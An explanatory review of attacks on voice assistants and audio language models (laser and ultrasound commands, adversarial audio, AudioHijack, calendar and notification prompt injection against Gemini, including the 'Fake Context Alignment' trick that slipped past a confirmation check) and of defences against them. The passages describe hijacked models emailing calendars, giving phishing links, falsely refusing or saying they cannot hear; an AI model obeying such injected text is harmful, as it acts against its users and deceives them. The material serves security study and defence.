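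To find out why a microphone responds to light, the researchers opened one and lit its parts separately. Light on the chip beside the membrane produced a small electric current, which the circuit treated as a signal from the membrane. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, that effect stopped, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They suspect that the light makes the membrane vibrate slightly, and that both effects contribute to the attack.

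The researchers tested 17 devices with a laser and counted a success only if the assistant recognized each of four commands three times in a row. According to the paper's summary, 5 milliwatts (mW), the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, is enough for many smart home devices. In the detailed results, five devices responded at that power or less. The others needed more, and the least sensitive phone needed 60 mW, which can injure the eye.

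| Device | Lowest power that worked at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Dot, third generation | 9 mW | Not tested | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

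"At least" means that the corridor ended before the attack stopped working. Where the attack reached a limit, success fell steeply. The Google Home Mini recognized 39 of 40 commands at 20 m, 27 of 40 at 25 m and none at 27 m.

In the most realistic test, the researchers aimed a 5 mW laser beam from a bell tower at a Google Home by a fourth-floor window in another building 75 m away. The command got through the closed double glazing, even though wind was shaking the laser.

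A spoken PIN did not always keep an attacker out. Google Assistant left PIN checks to the makers of connected devices, and the August lock that the researchers tested allowed unlimited wrong attempts. They wrote a program that spoke four-digit PINs in a synthetic voice, one every 13 seconds, until the door unlocked. Trying all 10,000 PINs would take about 36 hours, and finding the right one would take 18 hours on average. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it required the phone app, which limits the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN to 3 in 10,000. Anyone who could get speech to the microphone could have exploited the lock's weakness without using light, even by shouting through the door, though people nearby would probably notice hours of shouting.

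### What stands in the way in a real home

A laser can send a command from outside the house, but only if the attacker can see the microphone. A curtain or wall blocks it, and so does moving the speaker away from the window. The attacker also has to hit the microphone's tiny opening from across the street. Sugawara and colleagues avoided the need for precise aim by using a powerful beam wide enough to cover the whole device, but it worked at only about 10 m. They also gave a command with infrared light, which people cannot see, though for safety they tried it only at 30 cm.

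Ultrasound doesn't need such precise aim, but it fades quickly in air and passes poorly through windows and walls. An attacker outside the home would therefore need a transmitter inside it or, as in NUIT, a loudspeaker the household already owns.

The wake word was a weak barrier on smart speakers. Sugawara and colleagues found that speaker recognition was off by default and, when turned on, restricted purchases but not door unlocking. Phones checked the owner's voice, but only on the wake phrase. For each of the four phones and tablets that Sugawara and colleagues tested, one of 18 stock synthetic voices was close enough to the owner's to pass. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and passed its voice check with 35 of 89 others. These results are for voice checks from 2017 to 2020 and are weak evidence of how strict the checks are now.

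An inaudible command can still lead to an audible reply. One of the four commands in the laser tests set the volume to zero, which several devices allowed, while others could only be made very quiet. The device's lights also come on, which may alert somebody in the room but also lets an attacker with a telescope see whether the command worked. An attacker outside a closed window cannot easily hear the device, so an assistant that asked a random question before opening a door would be much harder to control by laser.

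The command also leaves a record in the account's command log. Sugawara and colleagues read the transcripts there to confirm their results on speakers without a screen. A household could find the same kind of entry by checking its own log.

None of these experiments took place in an occupied home, and those on smart speakers used models that are now several generations old. They do not show whether a current Echo or Google Home Speaker would respond to a laser or to ultrasound. *Sirens' Whisper*, however, shows that the flaw is also present in newer devices, since all three of its recording devices, two of them fairly recent phones, turned inaudible sound into usable speech.

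## How can instructions be hidden in music, speech or messages?

Besides sending inaudible commands, an attacker can hide a command in something the household hears or reads, such as a song, a recorded meeting or a calendar invitation, so that people notice only the harmless part. Adversarial audio is sound altered slightly so that a model detects something in it that people do not hear. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text or sound that an assistant processes, so that the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Some recent attacks use adversarial audio to deliver a prompt injection.

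### Finding the smallest change that works

A speech recognizer computes its transcript from thousands of numbers for each second of sound. Tiny changes to these numbers can greatly alter the transcript if their effects add up. An attacker who can examine the model's inner workings can calculate whether to raise or lower each number to make that happen.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, treated this as an optimization problem. If x is the original recording, t is the text the attacker wants and δ is the change, the task is to find the δ that makes this total as small as possible:

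|δ|² + c·loss(x + δ, t)

The first part measures the size of the change. The loss measures how far the recognizer is from transcribing the altered recording as t, and c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the change small. A program works out how the total responds to each number in the recording, adjusts all the numbers slightly and repeats this thousands of times. The program also caps the loudness of δ and lowers the cap each time the attack succeeds, until it can no longer find a solution.

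The researchers tried this on DeepSpeech, an open speech recognizer from Mozilla. They took 100 recordings of people speaking and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. The attack made DeepSpeech output the chosen text exactly every time. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech's. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a sentence, although this took a louder change. Making the recognizer miss speech was easier than making it write a particular phrase.

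DeepSpeech received all these recordings as files. When a loudspeaker played them and a microphone picked them up, the hidden text was lost.

### Why a real room gets in the way

Loudspeakers, echoes and microphones distort adversarial audio, as they do inaudible commands. The microphone also picks up other noises in the room, and the recording may start slightly earlier or later than the attacker expected. Ordinary speech usually remains recognizable under these conditions, but a minimal adversarial change depends on precise values. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disturb normal transcription destroyed the hidden text.

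The usual remedy is to optimize for many conditions at once. If r stands for everything that one particular room and its equipment do to a sound, the attacker replaces the single loss with an average:

average over all r of loss(r(x + δ), t)

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack that used more than 700 simulated rooms in this way, along with the typical distortions of loudspeakers and microphones. The attacker can't know the layout of the victim's living room, but a change that works in hundreds of different rooms is more likely to work there too.

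Hidden instructions must be louder to survive distortion. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, a change had to be about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the amplitude, to survive random noise, and about 15 decibels louder to survive MP3 compression. A sound that works through the air is therefore easier to notice than the near-silent changes in the file experiments.

### From songs to commercial speakers

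In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan and colleagues hid commands such as "open the front door" in songs. Kaldi, an open speech recognition system, transcribed every word correctly from the audio files. The researchers then played two of the commands from three different loudspeakers in a meeting room, 1.5 m from an iPhone that recorded the sound for Kaldi. Kaldi transcribed between 60% and 96% of the words in these recordings correctly. Counting words is more lenient than counting complete commands, since an assistant that misses a name or number may do nothing useful.

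The change had at most 4% of the original song's power in the file versions and about two thirds to three quarters of its power in the versions played aloud. In an online survey of 204 people, about 65% heard something abnormal in the songs prepared for playback, but many blamed the loudspeaker or the radio, and nobody made out a word of the command.

Kaldi was open to inspection, but the models behind commercial speakers are not. In *Devil’s Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) worked around this by building a rough copy. They sent about 1,500 clips to the public speech recognition service run by each target's maker and trained a small model on the results. They then looked for sounds that fooled both this model and an unrelated open one, expecting these to often fool the commercial device too.

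The method produced at least one working sound for 98% of the commands tested on Google Home, Amazon Echo, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. A sound counted as working if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 plays, so the chance that a single play succeeds can be far below 98%. A sound that worked only twice in 30 plays would fail 14 times out of 15. Needing several plays is less of a problem for an attacker if people take the sound for music, and no participant in the listening test identified a command after hearing it once.

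The recognizers in these tests are now old, but research on sound played through the air has continued with newer models. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model. Two to four seconds of noise, fed in as a file, made it output a chosen command in every trial, including one to delete calendar events. They then prepared the noise for time shifts, background sound and microphone distortion, which extended the attack to a loudspeaker playing near somebody else's device. They had full access to the model, and they counted a file test as successful if the model wrote the right words. The tests included no wake word detector, and no calendar events were actually deleted.

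Disrupting an assistant requires less precision than commanding it. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), phones recorded original and altered versions of 100 sentences played through a loudspeaker indoors. The word error rate was 7% for the originals and 78% for the altered versions. Such alterations could stop an assistant from understanding its owner but would not put a chosen command in the transcript.

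*Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026) tested injected speech that overlaps with harmless speech, as well as instructions in a foreign language, at distances of 2 to 5 m. The most successful combinations of model and attack still worked about half the time when the microphone was at a right angle to the source. People might hear such an instruction without recognizing it as one, so the attacker does not always need to make it nearly silent.

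### Hijacking a model through a recording

A user can ask an audio language model to transcribe a recording, summarize a meeting, identify a song or say what is happening in the background. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduces AudioHijack, an attack on models used in this way. The attacker is a third party who can alter the recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it.

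Such a model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. AudioHijack alters the recording so that the model begins its answer with a sentence the attacker chose, such as one agreeing to download a file. The model may then continue as if the user had asked for that download.

To find the alteration, the researchers minimized a total with three parts:

average loss over many requests + α·(distance from a natural echo) + β·(shortfall in attention)

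The loss measures how far the model is from giving the chosen answer. Averaging it over 100 different requests, some typed and some spoken, makes the program less likely to find a sound that works with only one question.

Attention is the weight that a language model gives to each part of its input when it generates the next piece of the answer. In failed attacks, the model gave more attention to the user's request than to the altered recording. The third part of the total therefore adds a penalty whenever attention to the recording falls below a minimum.

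The remaining part disguises the change. Changes added directly to a recording often sound like electronic noise, so AudioHijack instead reshapes short stretches of the recording much as a room's echo would, and the penalty keeps the result close to a real echo. The numbers α and β set the weights of the disguise and the attention penalty.

Models that first convert sound into a fixed set of codes were harder to attack. A slight change in the sound often leaves the code the same, which gives no indication of how to adjust the sound further. The researchers replaced the abrupt choice of code with a gradual approximation while calculating the attack, and the resulting sound worked on the real model.

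### How often the hijack worked

The researchers tested 13 audio language models. In ten of the chosen answers, the model would misbehave without using any tools, by saying that it could not hear, refusing the request, spreading false claims, giving a phishing link or adopting a different persona. They tried each of these answers on every model with 100 requests that they had not used to prepare the sound, for a total of 13,000 trials. The average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

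Three of the models could also use tools, and the researchers gave them four: searching the web, downloading files, listing calendar entries and sending email. In these tests, the attacks' average success rates across models ranged from 79% to 96%, which is also the range the paper gives for all its tests. SpeechGPT did much better than these averages suggest, falling for between 15% and 42% of the attacks, depending on the misbehaviour. It has only 1,000 sound codes, compared with more than 16,000 in similar models, which leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustments.

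The hardest task required the model to list the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 95% of trials with Ultravox, 83% with Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% with Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which interrupted the attack.

Sounds tuned to many requests worked with far more unseen requests than sounds tuned to one. On Voxtral-Mini, sounds tuned to a single request without the attention penalty worked with 18% to 65% of unseen requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Tuning to many requests always kept the rate above 77%, and the attention penalty raised it by up to another 14 percentage points.

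The attacker does not have to alter the whole recording. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made Gemma-3n, the smallest model, respond in 97% of trials that it could not hear the audio. In a ten-minute clip, altering 15 seconds worked in 58% of trials, and altering 30 seconds worked in 89%. An attacker could therefore place the attack in a short passage of a podcast or recorded meeting.

The evidence that people would not notice is weaker. The researchers did not test listeners and relied on computed measures of sound quality, on which their echo did clearly better than ordinary added noise. They compared each altered recording with an echoing version of the original, so the scores do not show whether someone who knew the original would wonder where the echo came from.

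### The Microsoft and Mistral voice agents

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether the attack would carry over to commercial services. They took sounds that had worked on models running on their own computers and sent them to three voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. The first two agents in the table are versions of models that the researchers had attacked directly. The third, Voxtral-Small, processes sound with the same component as Voxtral-Mini but has a larger language model.

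| Intended misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes its persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The tool misuse included unauthorized web searches, downloads from the attacker's site and emails containing the user's information. Although the researchers did not know exactly how the commercial agents presented their tools to the model, the attack worked in more than half of the trials on two of the three agents. For each misbehaviour, they had selected 50 sounds that had already succeeded on their own computers, so a new sound would probably have a lower success rate than those in the table. They reported the problem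 to both companies.

The attack was mostly less successful on Voxtral-Small than on the closely matched models, and phishing links, which have to be correct to the last letter, rarely came through. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that attacks still transfer poorly between unrelated families of models. An attacker therefore needs the target model or a close relative, which is easy to obtain only when a company has published one.

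The AudioHijack researchers did not test a smart speaker or any other finished device, and supplied the altered sound as data rather than playing it in a room. A home would add its own echo to the artificial one. The attack is also designed for audio language models rather than cascaded assistants. Whether the attack could control a smart speaker from a television across the room therefore remains untested.

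### Attempts to catch the hijack

The paper also tests several defences. Adding a warning about hidden commands, with examples, to the model's instructions reduced the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, though it helped more against refusals and phishing links.

A defence called self-reflection prompts the model to compare its own answer with the user's request. It caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. It worked best when the answer was plainly malicious. A false "I can't help with that" was harder to detect because it looks like a normal reply.

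Two other methods disturbed the input and measured how much the model's predictions changed, on the theory that adversarial audio is fragile. Hiding some of the sound codes was moderately useful, but when the detector was set to make false alarms and missed attacks equally common, it was still wrong in 21% to 36% of cases. Filtering or resampling the sound worked little better than guessing, perhaps because the echo survived.

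The most effective defence was a simple classifier that detected the shift in attention behind the attack. It was trained on the difference between the model's attention to the recording and its attention to the request. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.98, and its recall, the share of attacks caught, was 0.93.

They then tested the check against an attacker who knew about it and adapted by drawing less of the model's attention. The check's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed nearly a third of the attacks. The attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

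Precision also depends on the share of test recordings that are attacks. If half were attacks, the two pairs of figures correspond to false positive rates of about 2% and 8%. Almost every recording in a home is harmless, so at those rates most alarms would be false. Running the check requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a home assistant's maker would normally have.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

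Instructions hidden in text need no calculation of this kind. The attacker writes them in ordinary words, sends them to the victim and waits for the assistant to read them. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to attack Google's Gemini assistants. They needed the victim's email address and a laptop, but no access to the model.

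In the attacks on home devices, the attacker put the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar component fetched the titles, and the main language model received the attacker's words along with the genuine entries. A language model reads both as text and cannot reliably tell information from instructions.

Google had prevented components such as the calendar tool from starting one another directly, so an invitation could not immediately operate a lamp. The researchers got round this by delaying their instruction until the user's next reply. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the main model called the Google Home component, which opened a window, switched on a boiler or turned on the lights.

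The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, including starting a video stream from the victim's phone and leaking emails. The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, mostly because the attacks were easy to carry out and relied on things people do every day. The rating is a judgement about ease and possible harm and doesn't measure how often such attacks happen. Some scenarios, including an email worm, extended what the team had demonstrated. The team shows that the attack can work on home devices but gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

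The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts and operated the home devices through the Gemini app on a phone, not a smart speaker. The user's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears on the calendar automatically. An invitation from someone who has written to the victim before is more likely to appear, so the researchers also consider attacks by a spouse, a boss or a former friend.

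Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, which the paper reproduces, Google said it had introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. The researchers estimated that a full set of defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium, but they did not test this estimate by attacking Google's repaired system.

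### A "yes" to a question nobody heard

Less than eight weeks after that statement, Or Yair, one of the same researchers, reported a way around the new protections. *Gemini's Secret Affair*, which the security company SafeBreach published on June 3, 2026, describes attacks that Yair delivered through phone notifications. The hidden instructions could arrive in a text message or an alert from an app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and they took effect when the user asked Gemini to read the notifications aloud.

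The old trick of waiting for a "thanks" now failed every time. But Yair noticed that Gemini would still open a window if it had just asked the user for permission and the user had said yes. He inferred that Google's check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply. An attacker therefore needed Gemini's output to contain a request for permission that the user didn't notice.

SafeBreach calls the method Fake Context Alignment. The hidden instructions made Gemini put the real question where the user would miss it, either in a language the user did not speak or in on-screen text that Gemini did not read aloud. Gemini then asked a harmless question aloud, such as whether the user was still there. The user answered "yes", and the system treated this as permission to open the window.

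Yair also used the misleading "yes" to reach functions that the calendar attacks had not. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task that read out recent messages. Because that memory belongs to the user's account rather than to one device, SafeBreach warns that an attack through a phone could affect the same person's smart speaker. It did not include a smart speaker in its demonstrations of the false memory and the daily task.

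A voice assistant suits this attack better than a chat window. After asking a question, Gemini opens the microphone and waits for an answer, so the attacker can count on a reply. People who use voice because they are driving or cooking are also unlikely to read the screen. A confirmation protects them only if the question they hear is the one the system applies their answer to.

SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on August 17, 2025, and on November 14 Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that Google made the change on its own servers and that researchers found no evidence of anyone using the attack in the real world. But Yair argues that such repairs leave the underlying weakness in place, because the same language model still receives the user's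 requests and the attacker's text together.

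## Can the assistant recognise a false command?

A command sent by laser or spoken in a cloned voice can produce the same transcript as a genuine request, so the assistant cannot recognise it from the words alone, but it might from the sound. Speaker recognition compares the voice with those of the household. Liveness detection checks for signs that the voice came from a loudspeaker rather than a person in the room. Other defences look for traces that ultrasound leaves in a recording, or stop the unnatural signal from getting through in usable form.

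| Attack | Whose voice is it? | Is a person speaking? | Is the signal natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest or neighbour speaks | Can stop it | No help | No help |
| A loudspeaker plays a recording of the owner | No help | Can stop it | No help |
| A loudspeaker plays a clone of the owner's voice | Only if it also detects clones | Can stop it | No help |
| A song contains a hidden command | Usually | Can stop it | Sometimes |
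| Ultrasound or light carries a command | Only if the voice is wrong | Possibly | Can stop it |
| A calendar invitation contains instructions | No help | No help | No help |

Every check in the last row fails because the owner's speech triggers the attack. When SafeBreach tricked Gemini, the owner said "yes" live and in an ordinary voice. An abusive partner with a voice profile would also pass every check, and none of the checks tests for a backdoor in the speech model.

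### A voice profile and a threshold

A voice profile is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a household member's recorded speech. The network computes a similar list for each new request. A common way to compare the two lists, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a1·b1 + a2·b2 + ...) / (|a|·|b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The score is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and near 0 if they are unrelated. If two numbers were enough to describe a voice, a profile of (3, 4) and a request of (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5·5) = 0.96.

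Speaker recognition has difficulty telling a cloned voice from the owner's. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a leading model wrongly accepted only 0.01% of other people but often accepted clones made by three systems. Genuine recordings of the same person typically have similarity scores between 0.6 and 0.8, and the clones averaged above 0.55. A higher acceptance threshold would stop more clones, but it would also reject owners with a cold. Training the cloning models took less than two hours on one consumer graphics card.

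An attacker may not need much of the victim's speech either. The experiments in *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) included clones based on a single sentence, and every clone scored above 0.70 on another speaker recognition model. Different models use different scales, so the two results can't be compared directly.

A voice profile protects only the functions the maker applies it to. Google and Amazon have tied calendars and purchases to a recognized voice, but the speakers in the 2020 laser tests did not protect door locks this way, and anyone in the home can use Gemini for Home. A profile may therefore stop a guest from accessing the owner's messages but not from controlling the lights. It is also only as reliable as the recordings it is based on, which an attacker might contaminate.

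### Detecting a cloned voice

Speaker recognition checks whether a voice resembles the owner's, so a good clone of that voice can pass. A separate detector can test whether software produced the speech. ASVspoof, a series of public competitions, has compared such detectors since 2015.

The latest edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), used audiobook recordings that almost 2,000 volunteers made with their own equipment. The people who made the clones could test them on stand-in detectors and adjust their software. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test also used filters designed to mislead the detector, the speaker recognition system or both. The attackers were therefore partly adaptive, but they could not tune their clones against the competitors' own systems.

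The organizers' speaker recognition system had an equal error rate of 5% when it only had to tell people apart, and a much higher rate against cloned voices. Two clone detectors that had done well in earlier competitions had equal error rates above 29%. The best entry reached 2.59% using models trained on large outside collections of speech, while the best entry restricted to the competition's own training data reached 8.61%.

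A home assistant would need to both recognise the speaker and detect cloned voices. Among the competitors who submitted separate scores for the two tasks, the lowest combined error rate was 4.32%, meaning the system could be set to wrongly reject 4.32% of the right people and wrongly accept the same share of other people and of clones. The best combined system in an earlier competition, *SASV 2022* (2022), had an error rate of 0.13%, and the organisers hoped this result would ease concern about fake voices. The later competition had far more speakers, more varied recordings and newer cloning software.

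Commercial detectors have since done much better on the same test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial detector, quotes an academic leaderboard on which four competing products had equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79%. The paper's detector caught at least 99.9% of the clones from 15 of the 16 attacks.

A detector can do well on one collection of cloned voices and badly on another. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) tested four of the top five systems from the competition's open category on several collections, using 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each.

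| Source of the recordings | Equal error rates of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, transmitted speech | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9% to 14.7% |

The systems did worse on older fakes, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of one collection more than any general sign of artificial speech. The figures for commercial products come from the ASVspoof 5 recordings, so they can't show whether the newer products have solved this problem.

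An equal error rate also depends on having the right threshold, which the maker of a product has to set before seeing any attacks. The system with the lowest error rate in the competition produced scores on a different scale from the organizers' preset threshold, and at that threshold it would have accepted every clone. The 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues shows that a simple conversion of the scores largely fixes this, but a maker has to know it is needed.

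The competition differs from a home in other ways. The combined test assumed that the attacker fed speech straight into a telephone system, with no loudspeaker or room in between. All the speech was in English and read aloud from books. Neural networks that compress or clean up speech can also leave marks on a genuine voice that resemble those of a clone, so a voice assistant that filters out noise this way might make its owner sound artificial to the detector.

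### Signs of a loudspeaker

Liveness detection can stop a perfect recording of the owner, which comparing voices cannot. It works because a small loudspeaker spreads the energy of speech across frequencies differently than a person's mouth does.

*Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector based on this difference. The detector computes 97 numbers from each recording and passes them to a single classifier, which makes it fast enough for everyday use. Its equal error rate was 0.3% on the researchers' own recordings, which covered 120 people and 15 playback devices, but 11.6% on a public collection. It also caught only about 86% of attacks in which the researchers adjusted the balance of frequencies to disguise the playback.

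*When the Differences in Frequency Domain Are Compensated* (2020) describes how an adaptive attacker can filter a recording before playback to cancel most of the distortion the loudspeaker adds. A detector that relies on this distortion then has little to detect.

Smart speakers have an advantage over phones here because they have several microphones. In *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2022), Meng, Li and colleagues presented ArrayID, which compares the microphones' recordings to tell a live voice from a loudspeaker. Room conditions and the user's movements affect all the microphones, so comparing the recordings removes some of that influence and makes the difference easier to detect. In a test with 14 playback devices, ArrayID correctly classified 99.84% of 32,780 recordings.

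Both systems are now old, and their best figures come from recordings that their own developers made. Results from the 2019 competition are a reason for caution about such figures. Detectors did well on simulated replays but substantially worse on real ones, most likely because the real recordings contained background noise (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, *ASVspoof 2019*, 2021).

Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei do not give outside developers access to the audio on their smart speakers, according to *METAGUARDIAN* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025). Only the maker could therefore add a software check to one of these devices. The paper also compares systems with extra sensors, including one that uses radar to detect vibrations in the throat of the person speaking. These systems have reported success rates above 90%, but a household would have to buy and power the equipment.

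### The traces that ultrasound leaves

Liveness detection might show that an ultrasound command did not come from a mouth, but the microphone also leaves more specific evidence. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018), which shares its title with Song and Mittal's paper, describes how to find this evidence. It presents LipRead, a system that includes both an attack and a defence.

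The attack, which split the command among 61 loudspeakers, triggered the wake word half the time at an average distance of about 7.3 m. It also worked from outside a house with the windows open, but not with the doors and windows closed.

The defence uses the squared term that makes the attack possible. If m is the hidden speech, the microphone's output contains m and a weaker by-product, m². A voice consists of narrow bands of frequencies around its pitch and multiples of that pitch. Squaring produces new frequencies equal to the differences between neighbouring frequencies within each band, from a few hertz to about 20 Hz. Human speech has almost no energy below 50 Hz, so a genuine command should leave that range nearly empty.

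Low-frequency energy alone is poor evidence, because fans, air conditioners and wind produce it too. LipRead therefore combines three measurements:

- how much energy the recording has below 50 Hz
- how closely that energy rises and falls with the strength of the voice
- how lopsided the waveform is, since m² is never negative and pushes it in one direction

Roy and colleagues recorded five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks. Their detector, LipRead, caught 98% of the attacks, and 97% of what it flagged were attacks. If the test had the same mix of attacks and human commands as the recordings, LipRead wrongly flagged about 4% of the human commands.

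The researchers also tried to defeat their own defence. An attacker can add low-frequency noise to hide the link between the rumble and the voice, but this raises the energy below 50 Hz, which LipRead also measures. To cancel m² with an opposite sound, the attacker would need to know exactly how the room and the microphone change both signals. The team made about 4,000 distorted commands that assistants still understood, and four kinds of added noise hardly changed the detection rate. They did not prove mathematically that a better disguise was impossible.

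Ultrasound fades faster than speech, so its strength should differ more between two microphones on the same Echo. The team proposed using this difference to detect false commands. The check worked well until the same team aimed two ultrasound beams at the device from opposite sides, which evened out the difference.

LipRead has fared worse on newer hardware. Ning and colleagues recorded an attack command 30 times on each of several devices and found that LipRead's three measurements varied by 17%, 22% and 81% between devices. On an iPhone 14 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a Xiaomi 14, the combined score classified the attack as genuine speech. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but their result is plausible because the traces LipRead looks for come from flaws that differ between microphones. A device maker could adjust the check for its own microphone, but an outside developer would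 find this much harder.

### Jamming a command through the table

A detector still needs a way to respond after it raises an alarm, and by then the assistant may have carried out the command. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead tried to disrupt the command inside the microphone.

SUAD first improves the attack through a table top. In a solid, different frequencies travel at different speeds, so a command spreads out in time on its way to the phone. SUAD works out the phone's position from the sound it makes when somebody puts it down, then alters the command in advance to counteract this. It also clones the owner's voice from about five seconds of speech to pass the voice check on the wake phrase.

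On six phones, SUAD's median success rate was at least 89.8% for waking the assistant and at least 82.8% for complete commands. The older SurfingAttack woke the assistant at most 74% of the time in the same comparison. On a wooden table, half of SUAD's commands still succeeded at 158 cm, compared with 110 cm for SurfingAttack. Plastic had blocked the original SurfingAttack, but SUAD worked through it at up to 127 cm.

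For the defence, the phone constantly plays a quiet masking signal near the upper limit of hearing. If an attack arrives, the microphone receives both signals at once. The squared term then multiplies them together as well:

(attack + mask)² = attack² + 2·attack·mask + mask²

The first part contains the hidden command. The middle part shifts the mask down towards the range of speech, where it garbles the command. Without an attack, there is no strong ultrasound for the mask to mix with, so ordinary speech passes through almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues adjusted the mask using a speech recognizer and attacks at random times and frequencies, until the recognizer got most of each command wrong.

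At 50 cm, the mask blocked more than 98% of attempts with SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack, and the phones still responded to normal wake phrases. The rate stayed above 98% when the researchers changed the timing or frequency of the attack. They did not test commands designed to survive the mask. The product of the attack and mask signals lies around the difference between their frequencies, so an attack far enough in frequency from the mask should leave the garbling outside the range of speech.

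The experiments also involved only phones. A smart speaker in a living room would have to play the mask day and night, and the mask's frequency, 18 kHz, is low enough for children to hear.

### A cover for the microphone

MetaGuardian blocks the signal before it reaches the microphone. It is a small 3D-printed resin cover with channels for normal speech and hollow chambers that absorb ultrasound. Each chamber absorbs best at a frequency that depends on its size:

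frequency = speed of sound / (4·(depth of chamber + radius of its neck))

To absorb sound at 25 kHz, a chamber's depth and radius must add up to about 3.4 mm. A single chamber covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Chambers that almost touch influence each other and absorb a much wider band, so Ning and colleagues needed only three.

A second part of the cover, a folded channel, disrupts adversarial audio by strongly amplifying sound between 2 and 4 kHz, where many attacks place their alterations. People can understand speech without much of this range, which carries detail in consonants, but an attack that depends on precise values fails when they change. The resin is also opaque, so it blocks lasers.

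The researchers tested covers on five phones and four smart speakers, including a fifth-generation Echo Dot and a HomePod mini. Each attack had 30 attempts:

| Attack | Distance | Share of attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of adversarial audio | Distances at which the attacks usually work | 100% |
| The same | 10 cm | More than 97% |
| Three kinds of ultrasound attack | Up to their maximum published range | 100% |
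| The same | 50 cm | More than 93% |

In a test with synthetic voices and 20 volunteers, the covered devices recognized every normal command. For uncovered devices, the paper mostly quotes success rates from earlier studies, so it is hard to tell how many of the blocked attempts would have failed anyway. The laser test measured only whether light got through the resin, not whether a command got through.

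The paper lists all nine devices as vulnerable to the three ultrasound attacks. This is some evidence that the weakness in older Echo speakers persisted into the fifth-generation Echo Dot, but it is not evidence about the model Amazon released in October 2026.

Ning and colleagues say that the cover does not work against an adaptive attacker who keeps switching frequencies. It also fails against electromagnetic interference, which creates a signal in the microphone's wiring without any sound. A smart speaker needs a cover over each microphone, and the covers are bulky and ugly. They also block the ultrasound that some devices use to detect gestures or people nearby. A cover that lets the owner's speech through will also let through a shout through the letterbox or a cloned voice from the television.

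### What a wrong refusal costs

Most of these systems have error rates that sound small. Suppose that a household makes 50 requests a day and a check wrongly rejects 1% of them:

50 × 0.01 = 0.5 wrong refusals a day

The check then wrongly refuses a genuine user every second day, or about 180 times a year. If the household faces one attack in that year, there are 180 wrong refusals for one chance to stop an attack. The best combined system with separate scores in ASVspoof 5 had an error rate of 4.32%, which would mean about two wrong refusals a day.

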